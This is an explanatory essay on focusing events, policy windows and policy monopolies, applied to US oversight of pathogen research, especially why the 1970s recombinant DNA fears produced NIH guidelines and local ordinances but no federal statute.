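# Focusing events, policy windows and the oversight of pathogen research

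## What are focusing events and policy windows?

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as an oil spill or a terrorist attack, that brings a problem to the attention of the public and policymakers at about the same time. A policy window is a short period in which a government can adopt a proposal that had little chance before. Political scientists use the two ideas together to explain why governments act on a problem after ignoring it for years.

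US oversight of research on dangerous pathogens is a useful test of both ideas because the events that prompted it have varied widely. Since 1974 the country has had a scare about recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from different sources), anthrax in the mail, two alarming papers on bird flu, mishaps in government laboratories and a pandemic whose origin remains in dispute. Terrorism led Congress to pass statutes, while the other events led mostly to guidelines, pauses and conditions on grants. Whether incidents involving artificial intelligence will have similar effects depends on why these responses differed.

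### Three streams and a window

Both ideas come from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three streams that run side by side, mostly independently, rather than a sequence in which officials notice a problem, compare the possible solutions and choose the best one.

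The problem stream consists of the conditions that people in and around government regard as problems. They learn about these conditions from indicators such as the unemployment rate, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft and revise for years, whether or not anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the balance of parties, pressure from organised groups, and the national mood, which in practice means what elected officials believe the public wants.

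A window opens when a change in the problem stream or the politics stream makes it possible to join all three streams. A disaster or a sudden jump in an indicator can open one by giving officials a problem, and they then look for a solution. An election can also open one, but the order tends to reverse, with a new administration looking for problems that its favored proposals could solve. In both cases the window soon closes because attention moves on, so a proposal that wasn't prepared in advance will usually miss it.

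Kingdon calls this joining "coupling", and the people who do it are policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as people who put considerable time, energy and resources into changing the agenda. Much of their work after a disaster is argument. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has studied disasters and legislation since the 1990s, writes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that they usually present the event as evidence that policy failed, and argue that it would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if the government had adopted their proposal earlier. Opponents have an easier task because they only need to slow things down until people start to notice what the proposal would cost. After school shootings, for example, the National Rifle Association and its allies object to "exploiting"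 a tragedy and warn against hasty decisions.

An open policy window does not guarantee that policy will change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, use the three streams to describe the gap between noticing a problem and adopting a meaningful solution, and point out that dramatic change may have to wait until policymakers are both willing and able to act. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews later work that divides the window in two. In the agenda window, entrepreneurs attach a proposal to a problem and get officials to take it up. In the decision window, the proposal has to survive vetoes, the balance of party votes and bargaining. A crisis can readily open the agenda window but have little effect on committee votes six months later.

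### What counts as a focusing event

DeLeo and colleagues count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book. They also report a common complaint that the researchers who followed him use the same terms but define them differently. "Focusing event" is one such term. Kingdon used it for a crisis or disaster, for a powerful symbol that catches on, and for a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

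Birkland would exclude symbols and personal experience from the definition of focusing events because neither has a clear time and place. People in politics make and spread symbols constantly, and an official's own history is a motive that a clever policy entrepreneur can exploit at any time. But a disaster reaches the agenda even when the people who run that area of policy would much rather keep it off.

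Birkland's own, older definition comes from *After Disaster* (1997). He was comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and needed a definition that would fit all of them and exclude most other news. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) call that study the gold standard among students of disaster policy. Birkland is one of the four authors, but the description seems fair. His definition has five elements.

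- The event is sudden. Specialists may have known that something of the kind would happen one day, but elected officials, most journalists and the public did not expect it then and there. Slow problems reach the agenda by another route. Birkland put pandemic influenza outside his theory in 2006, because people can see it coming in the case counts, and for similar reasons it is doubtful whether COVID-19 fits.

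- It is relatively rare. If hurricanes or mass shootings become frequent enough, each new one may stir less activity in Congress than the last.

- It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of harm to come. Under this wording a near miss can qualify, which matters a good deal for laboratories, where a worker's exposure to a pathogen may make nobody ill.

- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or a community of interest. Aviation has more focusing events than road travel, although flying is statistically safer, because a plane crash kills many people at once and car crashes spread the deaths out.

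- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. No agency or company gets a head start in deciding how to present it, and no campaign group can plan it in advance as it would plan a rally. An accident that a laboratory keeps quiet for months is a weak candidate on this count, whatever harm it did.

An event with all five features is still only a *potential* focusing event, because the features are visible on the day but any attention comes later. Birkland describes the theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains attention after the fact, and nobody can say how focal an event was until its effects have had time to appear. He looked for effects in the two years after an event, though he accepts that some fade sooner and others last far longer. He thinks someone who knows the event and the policy community around it can still venture a prediction, but any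 forecast about future incidents has to be equally tentative.

To test the theory, he measured harm by deaths or the value of damaged property, and scope by how many people the event might reasonably affect. He measured attention, the outcome he wanted to explain, as growth in the agenda around the event. Researchers usually count bills, witnesses at congressional hearings, newspaper articles and television stories. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo and colleagues use quarterly counts of *New York Times* stories and of entries in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say on the floor.

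Such counts leave out what people said. A hundred articles blaming a ship's captain count the same as a hundred blaming the design of tankers, and Birkland acknowledges that he did not study the content of the debate. He also concedes that scholars tend to pick fields in which disasters are common, which is close to choosing cases by their outcome. Histories of pathogen policy probably share this bias, because the well-documented incidents are mostly the ones that somebody in government reacted to.

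### An oil spill and a reactor accident

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled oil along the coast. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over legislation on cleaning up oil spills. Birkland found that public anger at the damage ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills.

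Ten years earlier, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had lost coolant and partly melted down. Many regard the accident as the most serious ever at an American nuclear power plant. Its policy results were much less concrete.

Congressional testimony suggests why. After the Alaskan spill, environmental groups came to hearings more often than before and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil companies came less often and talked about oil spills in general, since they had little to gain from the details. Viewers across the country had seen oiled birds and sea mammals in a place they thought of as pristine wilderness. Birkland suspects that the same spill would have mattered less in an industrial harbour, or twenty years earlier, when television could not have carried the pictures so fast.

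The nuclear industry's representatives, by contrast, were much more willing to appear before Congress and discuss the accident at Three Mile Island, because it had done no visible damage and by all accounts had killed no one. They could present it as a success because one layer of protection had failed but the others had held. Opponents of nuclear power saw the same facts as a narrow escape. By the late 1970s the two sides were already so far apart that each could use an ambiguous accident to support its position.

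The spill differed from the meltdown in how visible the harm was, whether the industry had a defence, and how divided the field already was. Congress in 1989 also had a long-stalled proposal, so nobody had to draft one while the policy window was open. Two cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, but the contrast makes it unlikely that an accident's technical seriousness alone determines the legal response.

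### Attention, policy change and learning

In his early work, Birkland assumed a fairly mechanical sequence in which something bad happens, officials investigate the causes, learn which policy failed, and fix it. By 2019 he considered this "at best incomplete" and wrote that the effects of focusing events are much more contingent than he had explicitly outlined. An event may break a deadlock, speed up an existing trend, or change nothing.

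His main reason is that events often widen a debate, even though one might expect them to narrow it to the failures they exposed. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 got weapons past airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress dealt with both problems, but the attacks also revived many older ideas, including better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport employees. Specialists had known about most of these ideas for years.

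The shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 produced an even wider spread of explanations. People blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and poorly funded schools. Congress responded with harsher criminal penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland attributes this largely to the limits on what Congress could do. The Constitution restricts its control over entertainment, local governments run the schools, and the gun lobby had enough influence to stop gun control. The proposals that survived were those that fitted the institution's powers. The same may be true when an agency that mainly hands out grants responds to a crisis with new rules about grants.

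Greater attention does not always change policy, and even when policy does change, people may not have learned much. Disaster researchers distinguish two kinds of learning. Instrumental learning is about whether existing tools work. For example, a laboratory might find that a standard method for killing anthrax spores sometimes leaves live ones. Social learning is about how people understand the problem, including whether anyone should be doing the experiment at all. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not proof of either kind, since many laws simply give more money to existing programmes.

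The link between disasters and better policy looks weak internationally too. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* compares 85 countries over eight years and finds that neither the number of disasters nor their severity, measured by deaths, economic losses and people affected, is generally associated with improved policy on disaster risk. The analysis accounts for differences in income, type of hazard and the initial quality of each country's policy. The study covers natural hazards such as floods and storms, so it does not settle the question for laboratories, but it gives reason to doubt that a big enough shock will improve policy by itself.

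Galanis (2026) uses a mathematical model of climate policy to argue that the worst disasters can set policy back. In the model, a disaster raises people's estimate of the risk, which favours cutting emissions, but it also destroys output, which leaves less to spend and makes each further cut more painful. When the damage is severe enough and politicians are impatient enough, the loss of resources outweighs the public's increased worry. The argument probably applies poorly to pathogen research, where safety rules cost little compared with decarbonising an economy. Still, a government in the middle of a pandemic is short of time and staff as well as money, and it could similarly become less willing to reform laboratories.

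Drawing on Birkland's research, Signé identifies three conditions that make a focusing event more likely to lead to policy change: the public already cares about the field, the causes and harms of the event are clear, and organised groups are ready to mobilise. *During Disaster* adds how people frame the event and which institutions are already in place. All of these factors depend at least partly on something other than the event itself.

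### Repeated events and policy monopolies

Kingdon noticed that events close together reinforce each other. All the mentions of aviation accidents in his interviews with transport specialists came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year. After a second crash, people may begin to see a trend rather than a fluke.

O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, tested the idea on floods. Some American states have adopted policies of buying out flood-prone land, and O'Donovan built indices of the events in the ten years before each state did so. The accumulation of events over the last three of those years appeared to help trigger the change. DeLeo and colleagues cite the study for the stronger claim that one-off events tend not to open windows, and that windows open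 as experience builds up. But O'Donovan's results also support the classic view of a focusing event as a trigger, and the finding about accumulation is exploratory. A run of events seems to make a window more likely, though a single large one may be enough.

The accumulation of bad news doesn't explain why some fields stay closed for decades while it builds up. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones answer with the idea of a policy monopoly, a small community that controls how people understand an issue and who decides on it. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for what became a widely used book, they set out to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and car safety. They found long periods in which policy changed in small steps and short bursts in which it changed very fast.

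Civilian nuclear power is their most detailed example. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which had the job of promoting nuclear energy, and a single joint committee of Congress ran the whole field, and the public expected electricity "too cheap to meter". This kind of monopoly lasts as long as the issue has a good image, because outsiders see no reason to interfere. Once criticism spreads, other committees and agencies claim a say. They describe the issue less favorably, which attracts more criticism, and the cycle continues until the monopoly breaks. They conclude that the nuclear monopoly had broken by 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon took over regulation.

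That was five years before Three Mile Island, so the popular belief that the accident ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States gets much of the timing wrong. The muted response in Congress is also less surprising, because the monopoly had already broken down. In biology, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also writes safety guidelines for the work it funds. It doesn't perfectly resemble the old Atomic Energy Commission, but it is similar enough to make the idea worth testing in biology.

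### Pathogen research and the bodies that oversee it

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. This also happens naturally through mutation. Scientists do it deliberately to learn how viruses evolve and interact with the human body, and in the hope of developing better vaccines and treatments. Most of this work is uncontroversial. The term became common in policy debates in 2011, when people used it to describe two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu. Since then, the dispute has been about the small subset of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily among people, cause worse disease or escape existing immunity.

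Dual-use research of concern, an older and wider category, is legitimate research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to do serious harm to public health, agriculture or national security. It includes work that makes a toxin more potent or a germ harder to detect, even where there is no danger of a pandemic. The two categories call for rather different precautions, because the main fear with an enhanced virus is an accident, while the fear with dual-use research is often that someone will read the results and misuse them.

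No single American body oversees pathogen research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes a mixture of law, federal guidance and self-governance, much of which developed in response to specific events.

- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH publish the general manual on laboratory safety. It sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels, from open benches at level 1 to the strictest containment, for often fatal diseases without vaccines or treatments, at level 4.

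- NIH issues guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA. Committees at each university or institute review the experiments.

- CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. The list had 68 entries in August 2024, and in 2022 the programme had 234 registered organisations and 8,516 registered individuals.

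- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy writes policies for all the agencies that fund research. In May 2024 it merged the rules on dual-use research and on enhanced pathogens into one policy, which was due to take effect a year later.

- The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, advises the government and has no regulatory power.

Only the Select Agent Program is based on a statute with legal penalties for breaking its safety and security rules, and it covers only what is on its list. Most of the other rules apply to laboratories through their grants, so an institution that ignores them risks its federal funding. Generally, none of these rules apply to a company that uses private money to work on an unlisted organism. The Congressional Research Service listed extending oversight to private research as an option for Congress.

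The responses differ so much in force that recording only whether policy changed would hide most of what is interesting. A seven-step scale, from the weakest response to the strongest, is more informative.

1. Nothing. Attention rises and falls, and the government takes no new official step.
2. Advice. A panel or an agency recommends something, and nobody has to comply. NSABB reports are of this kind.
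3. Guideline. An agency sets out how scientists should do the work, without the force of law.
4. Funding pause. The government temporarily stops paying for a class of experiments.
5. Funding condition. A requirement, such as review before an experiment starts, becomes a lasting term of public grants and contracts.
6. Regulation. An agency uses powers it already has under a statute to issue rules that bind everyone they cover, private laboratories included.
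7. Statute. Congress passes a law, as it did with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which requires the government to keep and enforce the lists of select agents.

Some measures do not fit neatly on one step. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA are called guidelines, but compliance is a condition of NIH grants, and the requirements can extend to a whole institution once it accepts the money. A pause may restrict research more than a permanent condition while it lasts, but it ranks lower here because it is meant to end. An executive order has no step of its own because the president uses it to direct agencies. Its place depends on whether they then pause grants, attach conditions to them or write regulations.

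## Why did fears about recombinant DNA produce guidelines but no federal statute?

The controversy over recombinant DNA began with a planned experiment, not an accident. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the product into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A microbiologist at another laboratory heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the step involving *E. coli*. Nobody had fallen ill, and hardly anyone outside molecular biology knew of the concern.

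Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the worry spread at a scientific meeting in June 1973, when a speaker reported that a newly found enzyme could splice DNA from different sources. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards and to publish the letter. The Academy turned to Berg. In a July 1974 report, his committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to other DNA that can copy itself. It also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. Congress therefore heard about the problem from people who had already chosen a solution and an agency to run it.

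### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They knew more about genes than about infection. When a British specialist in intestinal disease challenged the members of one panel to say who had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they probably all had too little experience. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed it.

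On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about legal liability, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to finish the work themselves. The next day they adopted a provisional statement, with four or five votes against. It allowed experiments to go ahead under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included physical barriers and "biological containment", the use of weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. A day later, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and made the statement an interim rule for federally supported laboratories.

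Fredrickson issued the full NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. This first version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for their own work, but a company using its own money could ignore them.

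According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to law partly because he thought scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could change them quickly as knowledge grew. But NIH had left out any procedure for revising the guidelines, and Fredrickson concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while the science moved on.

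He also had reason to hurry. By the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements from Asilomar were losing their hold on scientists, and critics in several towns were threatening to seek local rules or bans if federal standards did not arrive soon. He released the guidelines before NIH had prepared an environmental impact statement, which left the agency open to lawsuits, and two followed in May 1977. He was betting that the research would be better protected with guidelines in place than without them. That seems to have worked with Congress, but the guidelines came too late to prevent local action in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

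### Cambridge holds a hearing

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. Its public notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the first meeting. But some Harvard biologists objected, a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes Vellucci as a politician who had fought the universities for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, the city council held its first hearing on the same day that NIH issued its guidelines.

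Vellucci treated the laboratory as a public health issue for a crowded city. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the university built the laboratory in the dean's home town, and the dean answered that he would sympathise with the mayor. The council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by four months. Accounts differ on whether the moratorium stopped all recombinant DNA work or only work at the two highest levels of containment.

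During the moratorium a citizens' board studied the matter. Its members included a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, a hospital nurse, a social worker and an engineer. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, and they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February. Its ordinance prohibited P4 work, made the NIH rules compulsory for everyone in the city, and created a municipal committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to his provost that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that the city forbade experiments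 that NIH allowed.

### The bills of 1977

Congress had made one modest attempt before this. In late 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, who thought the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private, proposed a commission to study new biomedical science. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi report in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (2017) that the bill passed the Senate in May 1976 and died in the House.

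The serious proposals came the following year and grew out of a fairly mild aim. In July 1976, Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits had asked President Ford to find a way to apply the NIH Guidelines to all research, including private work. Ford's administration set up a committee of federal agencies, which reviewed existing legal powers and concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could extend the guidelines to every laboratory in the country. The executive branch was therefore asking for a law itself, and NIH had helped write the request.

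Three bills mattered most.

- **S. 621**, from Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas, came first, in February 1977, with a companion bill in the House. Spivak and colleagues record a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

- **S. 1217** began as the administration's bill, which Kennedy introduced that April and then rewrote. His version took the field away from the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), the parent department of NIH, and gave it to a new national commission of eleven members. Six of the eleven had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research. The commission would license laboratories and send inspectors. The Senate committee's argument was that HEW should not regulate research that its own agency paid for.

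- **H.R. 7897**, the main House bill, left regulation with the secretary of HEW, who would take advice from a committee of 17. Most of its members would come from outside DNA research, though they could be biologists. Local biohazard committees could carry out the inspections.

The last two bills also carried heavy penalties. Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories* (*New York Times*, summer 1977) reports fines of up to $10,000 a day in one and up to $50,000 in the other, but does not specify which bill had which.

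Accounts disagree on the number of bills. Fredrickson counts 12 bills to regulate DNA research in the 95th Congress (1977 and 1978). Spivak and colleagues count 14 unique bills from the release of the guidelines in 1976 to the end of 1978, though every bill on their list dates from 1977 or 1978. The list has 16 entries, but one is a resolution and two are House bills with consecutive numbers and identical tallies of sponsors, probably copies of one text. Removing the resolution and the duplicate leaves 14. Two of those, H.R. 4232 and H.R. 10453, seem to have proposed only commissions to study the subject, and leaving them out gives Fredrickson's 12. This is a reconstruction, but it fits what each source set out to count. Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977 alone and may have counted reintroduced versions separately, because S. 1217 was introduced in the Senate three times. Congress enacted none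 of the bills, and Talbot writes that none reached the floor of either chamber.

### The scientists organise

At first most scientists paid little attention to the proposed legislation. NIH helped to change that on 23 February 1977, when it invited leading scientists to read selected passages, including the penalties. Two weeks later the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum, which protesters disrupted by chanting "We shall not be cloned". Fredrickson writes that the acrimony there ended what remained of the scientists' indifference.

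That summer, 277 participants at two research conferences signed protests against the bills. One protest called the proposed controls unprecedented "prior restraints" and said nobody had found any sign of actual danger. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, led a coalition of more than two dozen scientific groups. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, Fields's article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, set out their complaints about Kennedy's version. They said it would create a needless bureaucracy, give non-biologists too much control, and fine people for violations when the government could simply revoke a laboratory's licence.

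But the coalition was open to some legislation. Its members wanted HEW to keep the authority and be free to modify the standards, and they wanted researchers to have substantial representation on the local committees. Halvorson thought the House bill met most of these conditions. Many researchers had asked Congress for a uniform national law that spring, after Cambridge and other towns began to write their own rules. The coalition's opposition explains the failure of Kennedy's commission better than it explains why Congress passed no law.

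### Federal rules against local ones

The harder dispute was over pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state and local ones. Universities wanted a single national standard, while environmental groups wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules.

Early in 1978, Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the legislation for a House subcommittee, proposed a way out of what he called the "legislative morass" of the previous autumn. His discussion paper, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, described a stripped-down law that would apply the safety sections of the NIH Guidelines to everyone for two years, with a civil fine of $5,000 and a commission to study what should come next. Its pre-emption section would allow a local rule only if it was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill as "the most promising solution yet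 proposed". Zimmerman correctly expected intense debate over the pre-emption section.

Harvard, still unhappy about the Cambridge moratorium, lobbied hard for a strong pre-emption clause, which would override local rules. It joined two other universities in a group called "Friends of DNA", which hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's June 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened the clause. The committee's chairman, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Staff members found procedural errors in the draft, and another congressman, Paul Rogers, produced an alternative that restored the strong clause. *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, also by Chira, reports that the committee approved a version with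 pre-emption in March.

In the Senate, Kennedy, the bill's most important sponsor, firmly defended the right of towns like Cambridge to set stricter rules than Washington's, and he would not accept a clause overriding them. Aides told Chira that the bill probably could not pass without some clause of that kind, and that Kennedy was losing interest in the bill.

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act lets the government issue binding regulations to stop the spread of communicable disease without a new vote in Congress. The Environmental Defense Fund had proposed using it for recombinant DNA as early as 1976, and Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III asked HEW to consider it in May 1978. Zimmerman thought it would work legally but reported a widespread fear that a power stretched to cover recombinant DNA might later cover many other activities. HEW's lawyers were more doubtful and advised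 that the secretary might exceed his authority. Using Section 361 would have been regulation, step six on the seven-step scale. The administration held back from that too, probably in part because nobody had shown that recombinant bacteria gave anyone a disease.

### The danger shrinks

The evidence was changing while the bills sat in committee. The early fear had centred on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. If K-12 could pick up foreign DNA and become infectious, a spill might start an epidemic. In June 1977 about 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on the strain. Researchers described tests on human volunteers that supported the view that K-12 could not establish itself outside the laboratory. In July Sherwood Gorbach, a physician at Tufts University, reported to Fredrickson that the participants had agreed unanimously that laboratory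 workers could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen by inserting DNA into it.

Some of those who had raised the alarm were changing their minds too. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had been among the most cautious scientists. In 1974 he sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum to colleagues around the world and promised to stop some of his experiments. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, by April 1977 he was circulating a letter to the NIH director that argued for looser rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, now complained of "hysterics" who imagined monsters in laboratories.

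This evidence had limits. The Falmouth meeting dealt with only one bacterium, and NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant pathogens. The case for K-12 rested mostly on general knowledge of infection and four years without problems, rather than on experiments that deliberately tried to produce a dangerous organism. NIH had planned such a risk-assessment study, but opponents sued to block it in May 1977, and the court did not rule for the government until March 1978. NIH published its first plan for a full risk-assessment programme only in 1979. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, accused the agency of weakening its rules without scientific criteria. He had a point about the missing experiments, but the infection specialists were probably right about K-12. Talbot reported in 1983 that a decade of work in thousands of laboratories had revealed no actual hazard.

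The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. NIH lowered the containment level for most experiments, exempted those it judged least hazardous, and added a procedure for changing the guidelines. Kennedy's commission was never created, but Joseph Califano, the secretary of HEW, insisted on broader membership for the advisory committee. It grew from its original 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects. Each institution's safety committee also had to include two members from outside the institution.

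### Why the streams did not join

The problem stream was weak from the start. No laboratory worker had died, no town had suffered an outbreak, and the public had not learned on any particular day that something had gone wrong. The controversy therefore had no potential focusing event under Birkland's definition. Attention came from warnings, hearings and newspaper stories, which can put an issue on the agenda but leave it dependent on whoever vouches for the danger. The public had learned of this hazard from experts, who could later withdraw their warnings. An oil spill, or the terrorism that preceded the later select agent statutes, is evidence of harm that no one can withdraw.

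The few incidents that occurred were all about paperwork. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with another carrier, and senators questioned them that November. At Harvard, a citizen complained to NIH that Charles Thomas was doing experiments that required a higher level of containment than his laboratory provided. The inquiries found that he had essentially followed the guidelines but lacked NIH's approval. These cases embarrassed supporters of self-regulation, and they might have mattered a good deal if anyone had been hurt.

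In the policy stream, the guidelines were a finished solution that already covered most of the research. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on the advisory committee, notes that most of the money for recombinant DNA work in the 1970s was federal, so researchers knew they could lose their grants if they broke the rules. NIH enforced the rules after 1980 by penalising Martin Cline, a Californian physician who had tried the technique on two patients without permission. A statute would have extended coverage to private laboratories, but there were few of them in 1977. Congress also had a proposal ready when the Exxon Valdez spill occurred, but no agency had already put most of that proposal into effect.

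Zimmerman's and Fredrickson's accounts differ on the politics stream. Zimmerman blamed the failure of 1977 on scientists who misunderstood administrative law and on the many small amendments, and insisted that nobody had ever disagreed about the safety standards themselves. He was promoting a compromise, so he had reason to play down the conflict. Fredrickson gave more weight to the scientists' appeals, and wrote that legislators' enthusiasm "cooled progressively during 1977-78". The two accounts are fairly compatible. The lobbying delayed the bills until the danger looked smaller, and after that neither side had much reason to give way on pre-emption. In Signé's terms, the agenda window had opened easily, with more than 100 witnesses appearing before four subcommittees in 1977, but the proposals did not get through the decision window.

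The case also partly fits the idea of a policy monopoly. At the time, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called NIH's double role an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Other committees and local governments claimed a say, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect once an issue acquires a bad image. But the image recovered within about two years, and NIH kept control by admitting some outsiders. NIH had also supported legislation for part of that time, which a body intent only on keeping its monopoly would be unlikely to do.

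### Was it the promise of insulin?

Spivak and colleagues suggest instead that scientists could already see how valuable the technique would be, and that its tangible benefits may have outweighed the ethical worries. Their example is human insulin, which scientists first produced with recombinant DNA in 1978 and which promised to replace a more expensive animal product.

The timing does not fit this view well. Genentech announced the result on 6 September 1978. By then the bills of 1977 had been stuck for about a year, and Kennedy had been losing enthusiasm for his own bill since at least June. An earlier, vaguer promise could still have played a part. The work on rat insulin dates from early 1977, and the scientists who signed that summer's two protests (137 on one, 140 on the other) were close enough to the field to know what it might lead to. One of the protests warned Congress that regulation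 could deprive society of improvements in health, agriculture and industry.

Supporters of the bills also knew about the benefits. Both the Senate and House bills acknowledged them in their opening sections, then proposed licences and fines. Commercial promise even helped the case for a law, because it would draw more of the research into companies, where the NIH rules did not apply. Chira reported that one argument for national legislation was the prospect of industry profiting from the technique. The promise of the technology probably made legislators more willing to listen to scientists, but it doesn't by itself explain why Congress passed no statute.

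Cambridge is a further test because the economic promise became most obvious there, yet the city kept its law. By 1982 even Vellucci was looking forward to the tax revenue. Before a public hearing, he privately told the head of one biotechnology company that he was going to "roast" him but wanted the firm in the city.

### Where law did pass

New York and Maryland passed laws on recombinant DNA, as did a few towns. Besides Cambridge, Talbot lists Princeton, Amherst, Waltham, Berkeley and Emeryville. Krimsky and Ozonoff (1979), in *Recombinant DNA research*, saw these laws as a remedy for the main weakness of the federal guidelines, which was that they did not bind private companies. The controversy therefore led to binding law in some places even though it had no victims.

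Scheffler's explanation is that scientists had much less power in local politics. In Washington they could argue about national research policy with an agency that understood and depended on them. A city council had broad powers over public health, and its members answered to people who lived near the laboratory. The Cambridge citizens' board wrote that its varied membership kept worries about lost grants and departing researchers out of its deliberations. Local scientists were also publicly divided, and several Harvard and MIT biologists were among the critics.

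Timing may account for part of the difference. Cambridge passed its ordinance four months before the Falmouth workshop, when the danger looked more serious. But Princeton and Amherst acted in 1978 and Waltham in 1981, after the experts had declared K-12 harmless, and about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules by 2024. Weak scientific influence also wasn't enough by itself to produce a law. Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, debated an ordinance but did not pass it, and five states considered laws without adopting them.

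Most of the local laws were not especially strict. They generally made the NIH Guidelines compulsory, which is roughly what Zimmerman's two-year bill would have done for the whole country. When Biogen, a new biotechnology company, chose Cambridge for a laboratory in 1980, no federal rule bound it, but the city required health monitoring, inspections and fees. Biogen accepted these requirements but asked Cambridge not to reopen the whole permit every year.

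## Why did terrorism produce statutes?

Congress passed a law on dangerous microbes in 1996, nineteen years after Kennedy's bill stalled, and two stronger ones in 2001 and 2002. Each law was part of a larger bill that members were already advancing in response to terrorism.

| Law | Signed | Final votes (House, Senate) | Days from attack to law | What it regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
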